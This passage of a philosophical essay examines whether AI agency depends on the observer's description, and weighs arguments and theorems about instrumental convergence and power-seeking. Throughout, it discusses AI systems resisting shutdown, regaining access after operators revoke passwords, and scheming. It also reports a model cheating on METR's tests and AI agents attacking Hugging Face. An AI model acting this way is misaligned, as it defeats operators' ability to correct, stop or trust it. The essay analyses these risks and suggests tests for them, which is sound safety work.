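The constant k is the same for every gas. The law is precise because the number of atoms is so large. In a sample of 100 atoms that exchange heat with their surroundings, the average kinetic energy fluctuates by about 8%, but in a sample of 10²² atoms it fluctuates by only about one part in a hundred billion.

Some coarse descriptions are better than others here as well. In certain crystals, the magnetic directions of the nuclei exchange energy with the vibrating atoms so slowly that physicists assign each its own temperature for minutes at a time. A description with a single temperature for the whole crystal would wrongly predict that no heat flows inside it. Which description is better depends on how fast the parts exchange energy, which the physicist doesn't choose.

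So science can study a property that depends on a frame. Abel and colleagues would accept this, since they think a science of agency needs frames. But the comparison doesn't show that agency has laws of its own. Nobody has found an equation that connects the probability that a system is an agent with how much it can achieve, as the gas law connects temperature with pressure. A physicist can also rely on the gas law for a sample she has never heated, whereas a description that fits an AI system's past behavior may not hold in new situations. This is why Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to jbkjr that the intentional stance can't by itself support arguments about AI risk.

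## Whether the harm depends on the description

Shah's reply can also be used to reassure people. If the intentional stance can't support the arguments about AI risk, perhaps nothing can. People fear advanced AI because they expect strong optimizers with the wrong aim. But a system optimizes only relative to a state space, target, baseline and boundary that somebody chose, and someone who chooses differently may find only a weak optimizer in the same machine, or none. Real dangers don't depend on how people describe them. On this view, then, the optimizer that people fear is only a way of describing the machine.

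Yoshua Bengio and colleagues claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI system needs three properties to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control. One of the three is goal-directedness, which a system has if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Abel and colleagues claim that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on an arbitrary choice of frame. Together, these claims seem to imply that whether a system poses these dangers also depends on that choice, though neither group draws this conclusion.

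The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a child who can't swim is in danger only in deep water. "Deep" needs a comparison, since the same pond can be deep for a child and shallow for a horse. But the claim about the child is true only if "deep" means too deep for this child to stand in, and whether the pond is that deep is a plain fact. The claim that danger requires a goal likewise needs a particular sense of "goal". Once Bengio and colleagues specify that sense, switching to another doesn't make a system any safer.

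### Machines without motives

Searle came close to the reassuring argument in his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far surpass people. A 2017 post on the blog New Savanna, *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence*, reproduces the central passage, in which Searle restates his view that people assign computation to machines. He wrote that in a pocket calculator, only the changes of electronic state are observer-independent.

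Searle applied this view to Bostrom's warnings. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so the prospect of their rising up and killing people by themselves "is not a real danger". *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes these lines along with Searle's answer to the reply that only behavior matters. Searle agreed that this is true for many purposes, since nobody cares whether an autopilot is conscious. But he wrote that if people are worried about a *maliciously motivated* superintelligence, the malice has to be real, which is impossible without consciousness.

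Searle may be right that malice requires consciousness, but an unconscious computer could still kill someone without malice. He himself found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognize, and those robots would have no motives either. He also counts a computer's changes of electronic state as observer-independent, and those changes open valves and move money. If a computer controls the gates of a dam, the valley floods when the right voltages reach the motors, whether or not anybody interprets them as a computation.

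Hibbard replied that Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI comes from its behavior. Google put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, though presumably nobody there thought a car might want to hurt pedestrians. Hibbard also listed dangers that don't involve malice. A computer might change the source of its approval, for example by modifying the people who give it, and people competing with one another might use very capable machines carelessly.

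Another reply works even if Searle was right about machine minds. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström points out that Searle admitted a computer might in principle duplicate all of a person's outward behavior. Such a computer would need something that plays the part of a desire, which Häggström calls a "z-desire". A chess program that adjusts itself by playing against itself may come to value having both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Searle would have to say that the program only z-desires this, but it would still move its rooks there. Häggström sees no reason why a far more capable machine couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity.

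His example shows that the prefix makes no difference to what the machine does, but not that any machine is likely to form that particular z-desire. The chess program came to prefer putting rooks on the c-file, which is a legal move in a game where people had already fixed every legal move and what counts as winning.

The philosopher David Chalmers avoided the dispute in 2010 by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence means only a system's outputs and its dispositions to produce them, according to a reply that quotes him in Forumite's thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022). He thought systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes the same point with the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of the missile's path is that it has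 the goal of hitting its target, and a pilot it was chasing would not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals.

Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agreed with Searle that computers can't think or know anything, but rejected his division of phenomena into relative and absolute. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi argued that many phenomena are *relational*. For example, whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but sand is never food. He thought the pressing question was what people's surroundings are gradually enabling digital systems to achieve.

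Poisons are relational in the same way. A dose of chocolate that does a person no harm can kill a dog. The danger depends on the animal, not on how anyone describes it, so a dog's owner has good reason to worry even though toxicity is relative.

### A hospital that never operates

In the alignment debate, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope probably come closest to the reassuring argument. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they argue against the fear of *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. They reject what they call goal realism, the view that an AI system contains a goal that explains the rest of its behavior. They instead defend goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way of sorting patterns of behavior that people may or may not choose to apply to a system. They write that goal realism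 relies on "a trick of language", because calling a component an "objective" invites readers to imagine the system wanting something.

This is only part of their case. Belrose later explained that the section was a fallback argument for readers who weren't persuaded by the main objection, which concerns how to reason about the number of possible goals. Belrose and Pope also admit that goal reductionism leaves major questions open, including which patterns of behavior will prevail in situations unlike those in training. Their optimism therefore rests largely on the empirical claim that neural networks tend to apply what they have learned to new situations in the way people want. They don't infer safety from the fact that goals are a matter of description.

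One of Belrose and Pope's own examples shows why that inference would fail. A hospital uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation. A second program, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital follows the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope argue that even a huge number of proposals wouldn't produce a scheming plan, such as blackmailing the administrators into canceling all surgery. The system would more likely find a plan that exploits flaws in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

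They may well be right about the blackmail, but a patient with a burst appendix would still be in serious trouble. We can describe her trouble without attributing a goal to the planning system, and deciding that it has none doesn't help her. The example also matters to the hospital's managers, because safeguards against blackmail would not get her into surgery.

### Two cars

Harm is relative to people, because whether an outcome is harmful depends on how the people it affects rank it. But their ranking stays the same when an engineer changes the boundary around an AI system or picks a different baseline. The patient ranks having her operation above lying next to a very clean room. Redescribing the planning system changes the target that an observer attributes to it, but not the patient's ranking. People may also disagree about which outcomes are worse, but they would have the same disagreement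 if a flood had caused those outcomes.

A car crash shows how damage can stay the same while other quantities change with the observer's frame of reference. A 1,000 kg car traveling at 20 meters per second hits a parked car of the same mass, and the two lock together. If we ignore friction with the road during the impact, momentum is conserved and the wreck moves off at 10 meters per second relative to the road. A car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, and its speed depends on who is measuring. The table shows the energies that four observers would calculate. The last three observers are moving in the same direction as the first car.

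| Observer | Moving car | Parked car | Wreck | Energy lost in the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing by the road | 200 kJ | 0 kJ | 100 kJ | 100 kJ |
| Traveling at 10 m/s | 50 kJ | 50 kJ | 0 kJ | 100 kJ |
| Traveling at 20 m/s | 0 kJ | 200 kJ | 100 kJ | 100 kJ |
| Traveling at 30 m/s | 50 kJ | 450 kJ | 400 kJ | 100 kJ |

The observers disagree about every energy except the last, which is the energy available to crush metal. There is a simple reason for this. For an observer moving at speed u, the total kinetic energy differs from the total measured at the roadside by

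−pu + ½Mu²

where p is the total momentum at the roadside and M is the total mass. The crash changes neither p nor M, so this amount is the same before and after, and it cancels when an observer subtracts one total from the other. Nobody could save a passenger by insisting that the first car was at rest, though it was, relative to its own driver.

The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Physics has an exact rule for converting between frames, in this case subtracting the observer's speed, but accounts of agency have no agreed rule. Nobody can prove what stays the same across frames without a precise definition of a frame, which Abel and colleagues left to later work. Someone who knows the outcome, the ordering and both baselines can calculate the score in bits against each baseline. But nobody can convert a score for one target into a score for another without going back to what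 the system did.

Physicists can also forecast the damage from any frame, so all four observers could have calculated the 100 kJ before the crash. Descriptions of an AI system, however, differ in how well they predict. People can recognize the harm afterwards under any description, but they need one that predicts well to foresee it. The comparison therefore supports the claim that harm doesn't depend on the description, but not the claim that any description is adequate for preventing it.

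### Shah's argument from tasks

If harm doesn't depend on the description, we should be able to state the worry about AI without claiming that anything really is an agent. Shah tried this in a comment under Flint's essay, starting from Flint's definition of an optimizing system. He defines a *task* as an environment and a target set of configurations. An object *solves* the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target. For example, a carpenter solves the task of making a chair if putting her in the workshop results in a chair, even when someone hides the saw.

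Shah measures performance on a task by how quickly the system reaches the target and how well it withstands disturbances. An object's intelligence is more *general* the more tasks it solves, the more varied they are and the better it performs on them. His argument for AI risk then goes roughly like this:

1. As AI systems become more general, people will give them more economically useful tasks.
2. The systems will also withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to switch them off.
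3. People might therefore end up with AI systems that form strong optimizing systems for some target that nobody wanted.
4. Such a target would tend to be bad, because human values are fragile, meaning that an outcome can lose most of its value if it leaves out just one thing people care about.

The argument doesn't attribute beliefs or wants to an AI system. It still involves a describer's choices, since Shah considers only "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, and excludes putting the air molecules in a room into one particular arrangement. But someone who thinks that nothing is an optimizer in itself can follow every step. To reject the conclusion, she has to deny a prediction, such as that a machine will keep producing some unwanted result after people try to stop it.

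Shah noticed that his definitions also cover ordinary software. An accounting program and its user together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, so the program solves the task. He suggested requiring the system to withstand any change in what people do. An accounting program would fail this test, because the accounts stop being correct if the accountant stops entering receipts.

The second step is the weakest. A chess program can respond to every legal move its opponent makes, but anyone can unplug it. A system's ability to withstand many disturbances of one kind is not evidence that it can withstand another kind, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect general systems to resist being switched off. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, which itself has to be argued for. Shah wrote only that the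 disturbances would "possibly" include switching the system off.

His version also leaves out some alignment concepts. He couldn't find a way to express *outer alignment*, which means that the objective developers train a system on is the one they really want. He took this as a sign that outer alignment might matter less than people thought. He had the same trouble with *intent alignment*, which means that a system is trying to do what its operators want, because the framework deliberately leaves out trying. He counted this as a drawback. The framework also can't easily separate what a system is able to do from what it would do. Shah remarked that he could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, and that someone who looked only at his behavior couldn't tell that he was able to.

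He did define *inner alignment*, which usually means that a trained system's own aim matches its training objective. In his version, an AI system is inner-aligned if it and its user together form an optimizing system for what the user wants. Flint suggested a variation in which adding the AI system leaves the user's target unchanged and affects only how quickly and reliably they reach it. For intent alignment, he proposed a system that reaches the user's goal in benign surroundings but might fail when something unusual goes wrong. Both men agreed that this misses the point of the idea, which is to look inside the system and understand its goals.

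We can recover part of the idea without looking inside the system. Suppose a delivery robot leaves a parcel at the wrong house. A better map will fix the problem if the robot was heading for the right house with a bad map, but if it was heading for the wrong house, a better map will get it there sooner. The robot's owner can find out which by giving it a better map, and she needs to know because making the system more capable helps in the first case and hurts in the second. This test works for parcels, but it is dangerous to use on a system that could do serious damage on its first try with the better map.

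### Pandemics and vacuum bubbles

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thought Flint's concept was too broad. In the review where she called his requirement about disturbances redundant, she warned that a theory of "optimization risks" would have to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming. It would even have to cover vacuum collapse, a speculative disaster in which a particle accelerator could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, starting a bubble that expands and destroys everything it reaches. All of these would be terrible, but they need very different solutions.

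Her remedy is to define agency as optimization plus learning. On this account, an agent can steer any world in a whole class of worlds, without knowing in advance which one it is in. It can learn how unfamiliar surroundings work and use what it has learned, whereas a vacuum bubble can expand in only one way.

Kosoy's objection is a good one, and it shows that a description can matter a great deal even if the harm doesn't depend on it. A flood and a burglar can both damage a house, but people who want to protect the house need to know which is coming. Floodwater is impressively robust, since it will get through a gap anywhere in a wall. But a wall without gaps that is higher than the water will keep it out, and the engineers who build one don't need to plan for the water to change tactics. A burglar who meets the same wall may fetch a ladder or bribe the guard.

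Learning comes in degrees, so it doesn't separate agents sharply from everything else. A population of bacteria that meets a new antibiotic can evolve resistance to it, which is a slow way of learning what works, but it won't evolve a way to disrupt the factory that makes the antibiotic. Appealing to learning also requires the describer to choose which class of worlds the agent should be able to handle. In practice, the people in charge of a system can often settle this by listing what they might do to stop it. For the engineer, the relevant worlds are those in which she has revoked a password, restored a backup or cut the network connection.

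Flint claimed that dangerous AI systems include more than goal-directed agents. Kosoy asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, and noted that Flint had offered only trees. Belrose and Pope's hospital planner might be one, since it keeps steering towards plans with low estimates but learns nothing once in use. If so, it supports Kosoy's view more than Flint's, because although it could harm many patients, the managers could end the harm by ignoring its plans. That would not be enough against a system that learned how to get around them. Kosoy agreed that people can create dangerous systems without designing them as agents, because she thinks agency can arise anyway and is hard to avoid in a sufficiently powerful system.

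### Why should the prediction hold?

In a comment on jbkjr's post, Shah broadly agrees with it. He accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but thinks that anyone who equates the two should conclude, "well, I guess AI risk wasn't actually about agency".

The argument for AI risk is that a system will do something after deployment that it has never done before, and that this will lead to human extinction. People usually explain this by saying that the system will be goal-directed and have the wrong goal. Shah argues that this explains nothing if "goal-directed" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system's behavior well. The stance has worked in the situations people have observed, but none of those involved human extinction. He thinks any reason to expect it to keep working in one that does has to come from somewhere else, such as how the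 system works inside, trends across earlier systems, or what kinds of behavior training tends to produce.

Another comment on the post gives the example of a metal ball that someone is moving with a hidden magnet. Suppose the ball rolls around every obstacle on a table and always ends up at a coin. An observer can predict its path very well by assuming that it wants to reach the coin. Her predictions will fail as soon as the person with the magnet leaves, and she could not foresee this from the ball's past movements without knowing what was making it move.

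jbkjr answered that we can demand more of the intentional stance. A description in terms of beliefs and desires could count as good only if it also predicts what the system does in situations unlike those already observed. To find such a description, people would need further assumptions about how the system works, and jbkjr thought that these would add to the intentional stance without replacing it as the meaning of "agent". Shah agreed with all of this. What was left of the disagreement was mostly about emphasis, and both accepted that calling a system an agent doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to expect catastrophe.

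Giving up talk of agency removes one bad argument for expecting harm, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to expect safety. It removes a bad argument for safety too, because if good predictions of a system's behavior in familiar situations can't show that it will pursue a harmful goal in new ones, they can't show that it will stay helpful there either.

In a later review of jbkjr's post, Flint praised Shah's comment and asked what people should do about AI risk if agency is in the eye of the beholder. He thought the intentional stance gave no answer. This is a fair complaint about the post, since saying only that agency depends on an observer dismisses the question without resolving the confusion behind it. But people can make the decisions Flint had in mind without a theory of agency. They have to decide which systems to deploy, what access to give them and how to stop them if something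 goes wrong. These decisions depend on what a system would do in conditions that nobody has tried yet.

### What the word still adds

People can report a harm without the word "optimizer". When hundreds of AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff could tell there had been a break-in without defining agency. The word is more useful before a harm occurs, because calling a system an optimizer is a prediction about how it will respond to obstacles it hasn't yet met.

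Suppose that on the engineer's test copy, the AI system has regained access to a server after she revoked a password and again after she stopped a process. She might describe it as having two habits, one for each obstacle, or as optimizing for access. Both descriptions fit everything she has seen, but they lead to different predictions about what will happen if she deletes the account. She might give the system a 10% chance of getting back in under the first description and a 90% chance under the second. If she thinks the two descriptions are equally likely, she should put the chance at 50%.

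If she deletes the account and the system gets back in, the odds become nine to one in favor of "optimizer". After a success against another new obstacle they are 81 to one, and she should give it an 89% chance of getting past the next one. If it fails the first time, the odds become nine to one against, and the chance falls to 18%. She made these percentages up, and a colleague might choose others, but the system's behavior will show whose were better. A system that gets around every lost password may do nothing when someone cuts the power, so she should also test the measures she would rely on in an emergency.

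The two descriptions also call for different precautions. She only needs to block two routes if the system has two habits, but she can't list an optimizer's routes in advance. She therefore has to limit what an optimizer could reach by any route, for example by keeping the backups on machines it isn't connected to.

Often it doesn't matter which target an observer names. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at little black dots, since it eats equally well either way as long as the black dots around it are flies. Belrose and Pope think the question has no precise answer and doesn't need one, because evolution only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet. That is reasonable for frogs in a pond, but a frog in a laboratory may meet black pellets, and then the two descriptions lead to different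 predictions about whether it will snap. AI systems meet new situations much more often than frogs do, because their owners keep giving them new tools and access.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was *trying* to do. She has a practical reason to ask. If the agent was trying to find the cheapest ticket, it will probably book a bad connection again, even on an airline it has never used. If it misread the date, she can correct the date. Measurements of how long a task a system can complete don't help her choose between these explanations because, as the paper notes, they track behavior without defining what a goal is. She could ask the agent for a flight where the cheapest ticket has a terrible connection and see which ticket it picks before it pays.

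## Whether the prediction of power-seeking depends on how goals are counted

The operator of a flight-booking agent can find out the agent's goal by asking it for another flight. People who worry about more capable systems want to predict what a system will do before testing it and without knowing its goal. They usually base this prediction on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same means serve many different goals. A system can't fetch coffee or prove theorems after someone has switched it off, so staying on helps with both. Shah's argument from tasks was incomplete without instrumental convergence or something like it.

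The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He claimed that certain achievements would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, resources, better thinking and better technology. Later writers grouped most of these together as forms of power. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that any such claim needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and questions whether the accounts philosophers have offered support any prediction of dangerous behavior.

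A plain count of goals can't show how large a share "a wide range" is. Gallow shows in *Instrumental Divergence* that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favor each one. To claim that *most* goals favor staying on, a theorist needs a measure that fixes how much weight each collection of goals gets. This measure is a second baseline that someone has to choose, like Yudkowsky's, except that it assigns default probabilities to goals instead of outcomes.

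### Counting by swapping rewards

The best-known results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their systems move among a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. A goal is a *reward function*, which gives every state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s by how well a system could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

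POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the system can expect if it starts at s, R(s) is the reward for s, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the system can't affect. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the engineer's AI system can either accept a permanent shutdown or stay on and settle in one of three states, and that it cares only about its final state. We define a measure over goals by drawing each final state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is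 optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. This share would be the same for any other continuous distribution, as long as all four rewards were drawn from it independently.

The same result follows without drawing rewards at random. A reward function that assigns 10 to shutdown and 5, 3 and 0 to the other states favors shutdown. Swapping the 10 with each of the other numbers produces three reward functions that favor staying on. Every reward function that favors shutdown has three such partners, and no two reward functions that favor shutdown share a partner. Turner and colleagues use rearrangements like these to define "most". A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, the claim is true of at least as many of its rearrangements as it is false of. They prove that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions when the larger set of options contains a relabeled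 copy of the smaller one and some further conditions hold.

These proofs cover only optimal policies in worlds that the system can observe completely. The result about shutdown also assumes that the system maximizes its average reward over an endless future. If it maximized only the reward from its next step, and had to enter a corridor before reaching the three states, it would choose between one corridor and one shutdown state, and the share would be 1/2.

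A choice can also give a system more power without being optimal for most reward functions. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, a roundabout route can lead to any of three final states, and a direct route can lead to only two of them. The roundabout route has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the direct route is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the state with the highest reward is usually one of the two it can reach.

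Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when they say "most", they count every rearrangement equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others.

### Decision-makers that don't optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument doesn't need an optimal system. In its simplest case, Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and get a cherry or an apple. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if every setting that leads it to the ghost can be rearranged into one that leads it to fruit. If each ghost setting has n such rearrangements, and all the resulting settings are different, then at least n times as many settings lead to fruit as to the ghost. (Flint's retargetability is about how small a change can redirect a system, while this is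 about how many changes do.) A system that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, but one that maximizes utility is, and so is one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1.

A system that ignores its settings and picks one of the three endings at random also meets the definition. It avoids the ghost two times out of three, but nobody would say it was seeking power. The theorem is therefore more about how many outcomes each action can lead to than about the system's goals.

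The prediction of power-seeking also depends on whether goals concern outcomes or actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that only climbing down a ladder will save him. If a goal assigns rewards to final outcomes, climbing down is best for most goals, because a living player can reach many more outcomes than a dead one. If a goal assigns a reward to the first move itself, some other move is best for four fifths of goals, and the player dies. Turner and Tadepalli consider systems with goals about moves less worrying but also less useful. Their being less useful is a good reason to expect developers to build systems with goals about outcomes, but that reason depends on what developers want rather than on how many goals lead to power-seeking.

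A system's skill also limits its options. DQN, an older learning algorithm, can't find its way out of the game's first room, so no choice of rewards will make it go after treasure outside. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably can be retargeted toward that treasure. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable and that, for most reward functions, sufficiently advanced training will produce systems that tend to seek power.

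### Nine ways to be switched off

In the engineer's example, shutdown counts as one state because we described it as one. If she instead distinguishes nine shutdown states by what is left on the disk, there are twelve final states, and the system is still running in only three. If all twelve have independent rewards, staying on is optimal for only 1/4 of reward functions, so the prediction seems to have reversed even though the machine is the same.

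But it reverses only if the system can choose among the nine. The table shows the results for other cases, again with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| How shutdown works | Share of reward functions that favor staying on |
|---|---|
| One shutdown state | 75% |
| Nine states, and the system chooses among them | 25% |
| Nine states, but the system always ends up in the same one | 75% |
| Nine states, and chance decides among them | 86% |
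| Nine states to choose from, all with the same reward | 75% |

When chance decides, shutting down is worth the average of nine rewards, which is rarely high, while staying on is worth the best of three other rewards, which is usually high. If the average is m, the probability that all three other rewards fall below it is m³. Averaged over the possible values of m, this probability is 5/36, so staying on is optimal in the remaining 31/36 of cases.

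Which outcomes a system can choose between is a physical fact. When a computer loses power, its memory chips might settle into any of countless states, and describing those states separately gives the computer no new options if it can't control which one occurs. But if it can choose which of nine reports to save before it stops, it has nine options. An engineer can check this by asking for different reports and looking at the disk.

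The last row of the table shows that the prediction doesn't depend only on physical options. A system that wants only to make paperclips has no reason to care which report it leaves behind. The measure gives every state an independent reward, which amounts to assuming that goals depend on all the differences the describer has listed.

The theorist can also change the measure without changing the states. Suppose she returns to a single shutdown state but draws its reward from between 0 and 2, because she expects developers to reward systems for accepting shutdown. Staying on is then optimal for only 3/8 of reward functions. No fact about the system's options rules this measure out. To defend or reject it, she would need to know something about how developers train systems.

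### Results that hold for many measures

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids relying on a single measure by looking for results that hold for every measure that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions and gives no weight to complete indifference. On his simplest definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and some more. Under any of these measures, an agent choosing between two such situations is more likely than not to choose the one that gives it more power. If the extra distributions extend the original set in every direction, as those gained from money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

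Survival fits this definition if a running system could get the same results as a stopped one by doing nothing. Suppose this is true of the engineer's system. Staying on is then strictly better for 3/4 of reward functions and equally good for the rest, so a system that breaks ties by coin toss stays on with probability 7/8. If we split shutdown into nine states that the system can choose among, the probability falls to 5/8. It can't fall below 1/2 however many states we add, because a running system can still get any shutdown result by idling.

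This makes Tarsney's result much harder to overturn by redescription, but it depends on a strong assumption. An idling system still uses electricity, and an operator who has ordered a shutdown will react when she finds it running. Tarsney accepts that most real choices close off some possibilities while keeping others, so we often can't rank the options by power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the prediction is least informative about the systems that people can safely test.

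Gallow starts from similar ignorance about an agent's goals but finds less support for predicting power-seeking. He assumes that we expect every possible world to satisfy the agent's desires equally well on average, that better and worse surprises are equally likely, and that learning how much the agent likes one world gives us no information about the others. On these assumptions, an agent making a one-off choice is as likely to prefer action A to action B as B to A. This is compatible with the 3/4 in the engineer's example, because staying on leads to a further choice among three states, and Gallow does find a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. He also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving one's desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

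He doesn't find a general bias towards survival or gathering resources. A highly disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ceasing to exist than by surviving. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources, because doing so would delay the delivery.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a loss to an agent whatever its goals are, and claims to derive the direction of the resulting incentive without assuming any distribution over goals. It acknowledges that predicting what the agent will do also requires the incentive's magnitude. If a system would lose 1 unit of utility by being shut down and 2 by resisting, it has an incentive to avoid shutdown but does better by accepting it.

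### Three strengths of the thesis

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defense of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support an argument for catastrophe. The weakest version is that some things would be *useful* for many different goals. A stronger version is that many agents would *pursue* those things. The argument for catastrophe requires agents to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

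Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and even fewer want to rule the world.

The same gap appears in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, who prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but only conjecture that optimal systems would gather resources at other agents' expense. Power in their sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, so a system whose goal is to save whales also has reason to seek it. Thorstad is right that these results fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. But avoiding shutdown is a serious problem by itself, because the engineer may need to stop a system that is damaging her servers by mistake.

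Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that a system can never leave and in which it can do only harmless things, such as count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the reasoning that favored avoiding shutdown now favors entering Dreamland. Designers could then remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If we reply that an intelligent system would regard Dreamland's states as much the same, we concede that the number of states doesn't determine what it will do.

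This works well against arguments that count states, since it depends on the difference between the 25% and the final 75% in the table. It doesn't refute Tarsney's result. If a system outside Dreamland can count sheep in all the ways it could inside and also do other things, staying outside still gives it more power by his definition.

The informal defense starts from the claim that AI systems will be misaligned, and Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but no threat to anyone. To support the argument for catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about whether people are disempowered, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

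### An arbitrary measure and an irrelevant one

Thorstad's last objection to the theorems is that training doesn't draw goals from the theorists' measure, which is a separate complaint from saying they chose that measure arbitrarily. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values describes a person who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky not to be that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of the values favor a crime, yet he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

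Even if everyone agreed on a measure over goals, we would still need a reason to think that training resembles a random draw from it before using it to predict an AI's goals. Nearly every arrangement of the letters in a novel is gibberish, for example, but we don't expect novelists to write gibberish, because novelists don't choose letters at random. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that training resembles a random draw, but describes doubts about this as fair.

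Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe what to expect of an arbitrary reward function when we have no other information, and that we do have some, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They reply that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The goal of a trained system may also differ from the reward used to train it. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training without ensuring that the network will try to obtain reward in new situations. They speculate that different rewards would produce different internal goals. This is plausible, but it doesn't let us infer the share of trained systems that would seek power from the share of reward functions that encourage it.

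Training can supply a less arbitrary measure. A developer could train a system 20 times from different random starting points and record what share of the results evade shutdown in a test. She would still choose the tasks, the test and what to vary between runs, but she would observe the share directly. If none of the 20 evaded shutdown, the true rate for that method and test could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

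### What trained systems have done

Simple trained systems sometimes acquire the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, when put somewhere with plenty of keys, began collecting them and ignoring the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then cut down whole forests in new surroundings. Both goals are close to what the developers wanted, so neither looks like a random draw from all possible goals. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, but training apparently led the agent to value them for their own sake. A system could come to value resources or continued operation in the same way, without working out that they help with most goals.

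Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but only weak evidence about what a system would do with a real task and real access. As Thorstad observes, a system with the goal of disempowering people would not advance that goal by revealing it.

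GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests and the attack on Hugging Face are less reassuring. Attacking an outside company is a much more serious failure than hoarding keys in a game. But neither case shows that most trained systems resist shutdown, let alone that they seek control over humanity, and we can't infer from either how often a given training method produces such behavior.

A developer could test why a system might resist shutdown by ordering it to shut down halfway through a task that it can finish only by staying on, and again after it has finished. If it resists only while the task is unfinished, staying on is probably a means to finishing, and letting it hand the task to another system may remove the reason to resist. If it resists both times, a handover probably won't help.

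## Whether a system's own target can be read from its behaviour or its internals

A developer might try to learn a system's aim from its behaviour by ordering it to shut down halfway through a task and again after the task is finished. To do this, she has to assume that the system is reasonably good at achieving its aim. A system that resists only while the task is unfinished might aim to be shut down but be very bad at bringing that about. That sounds implausible, but her test can't rule it out.

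### Splitting behavior into a planner and a goal

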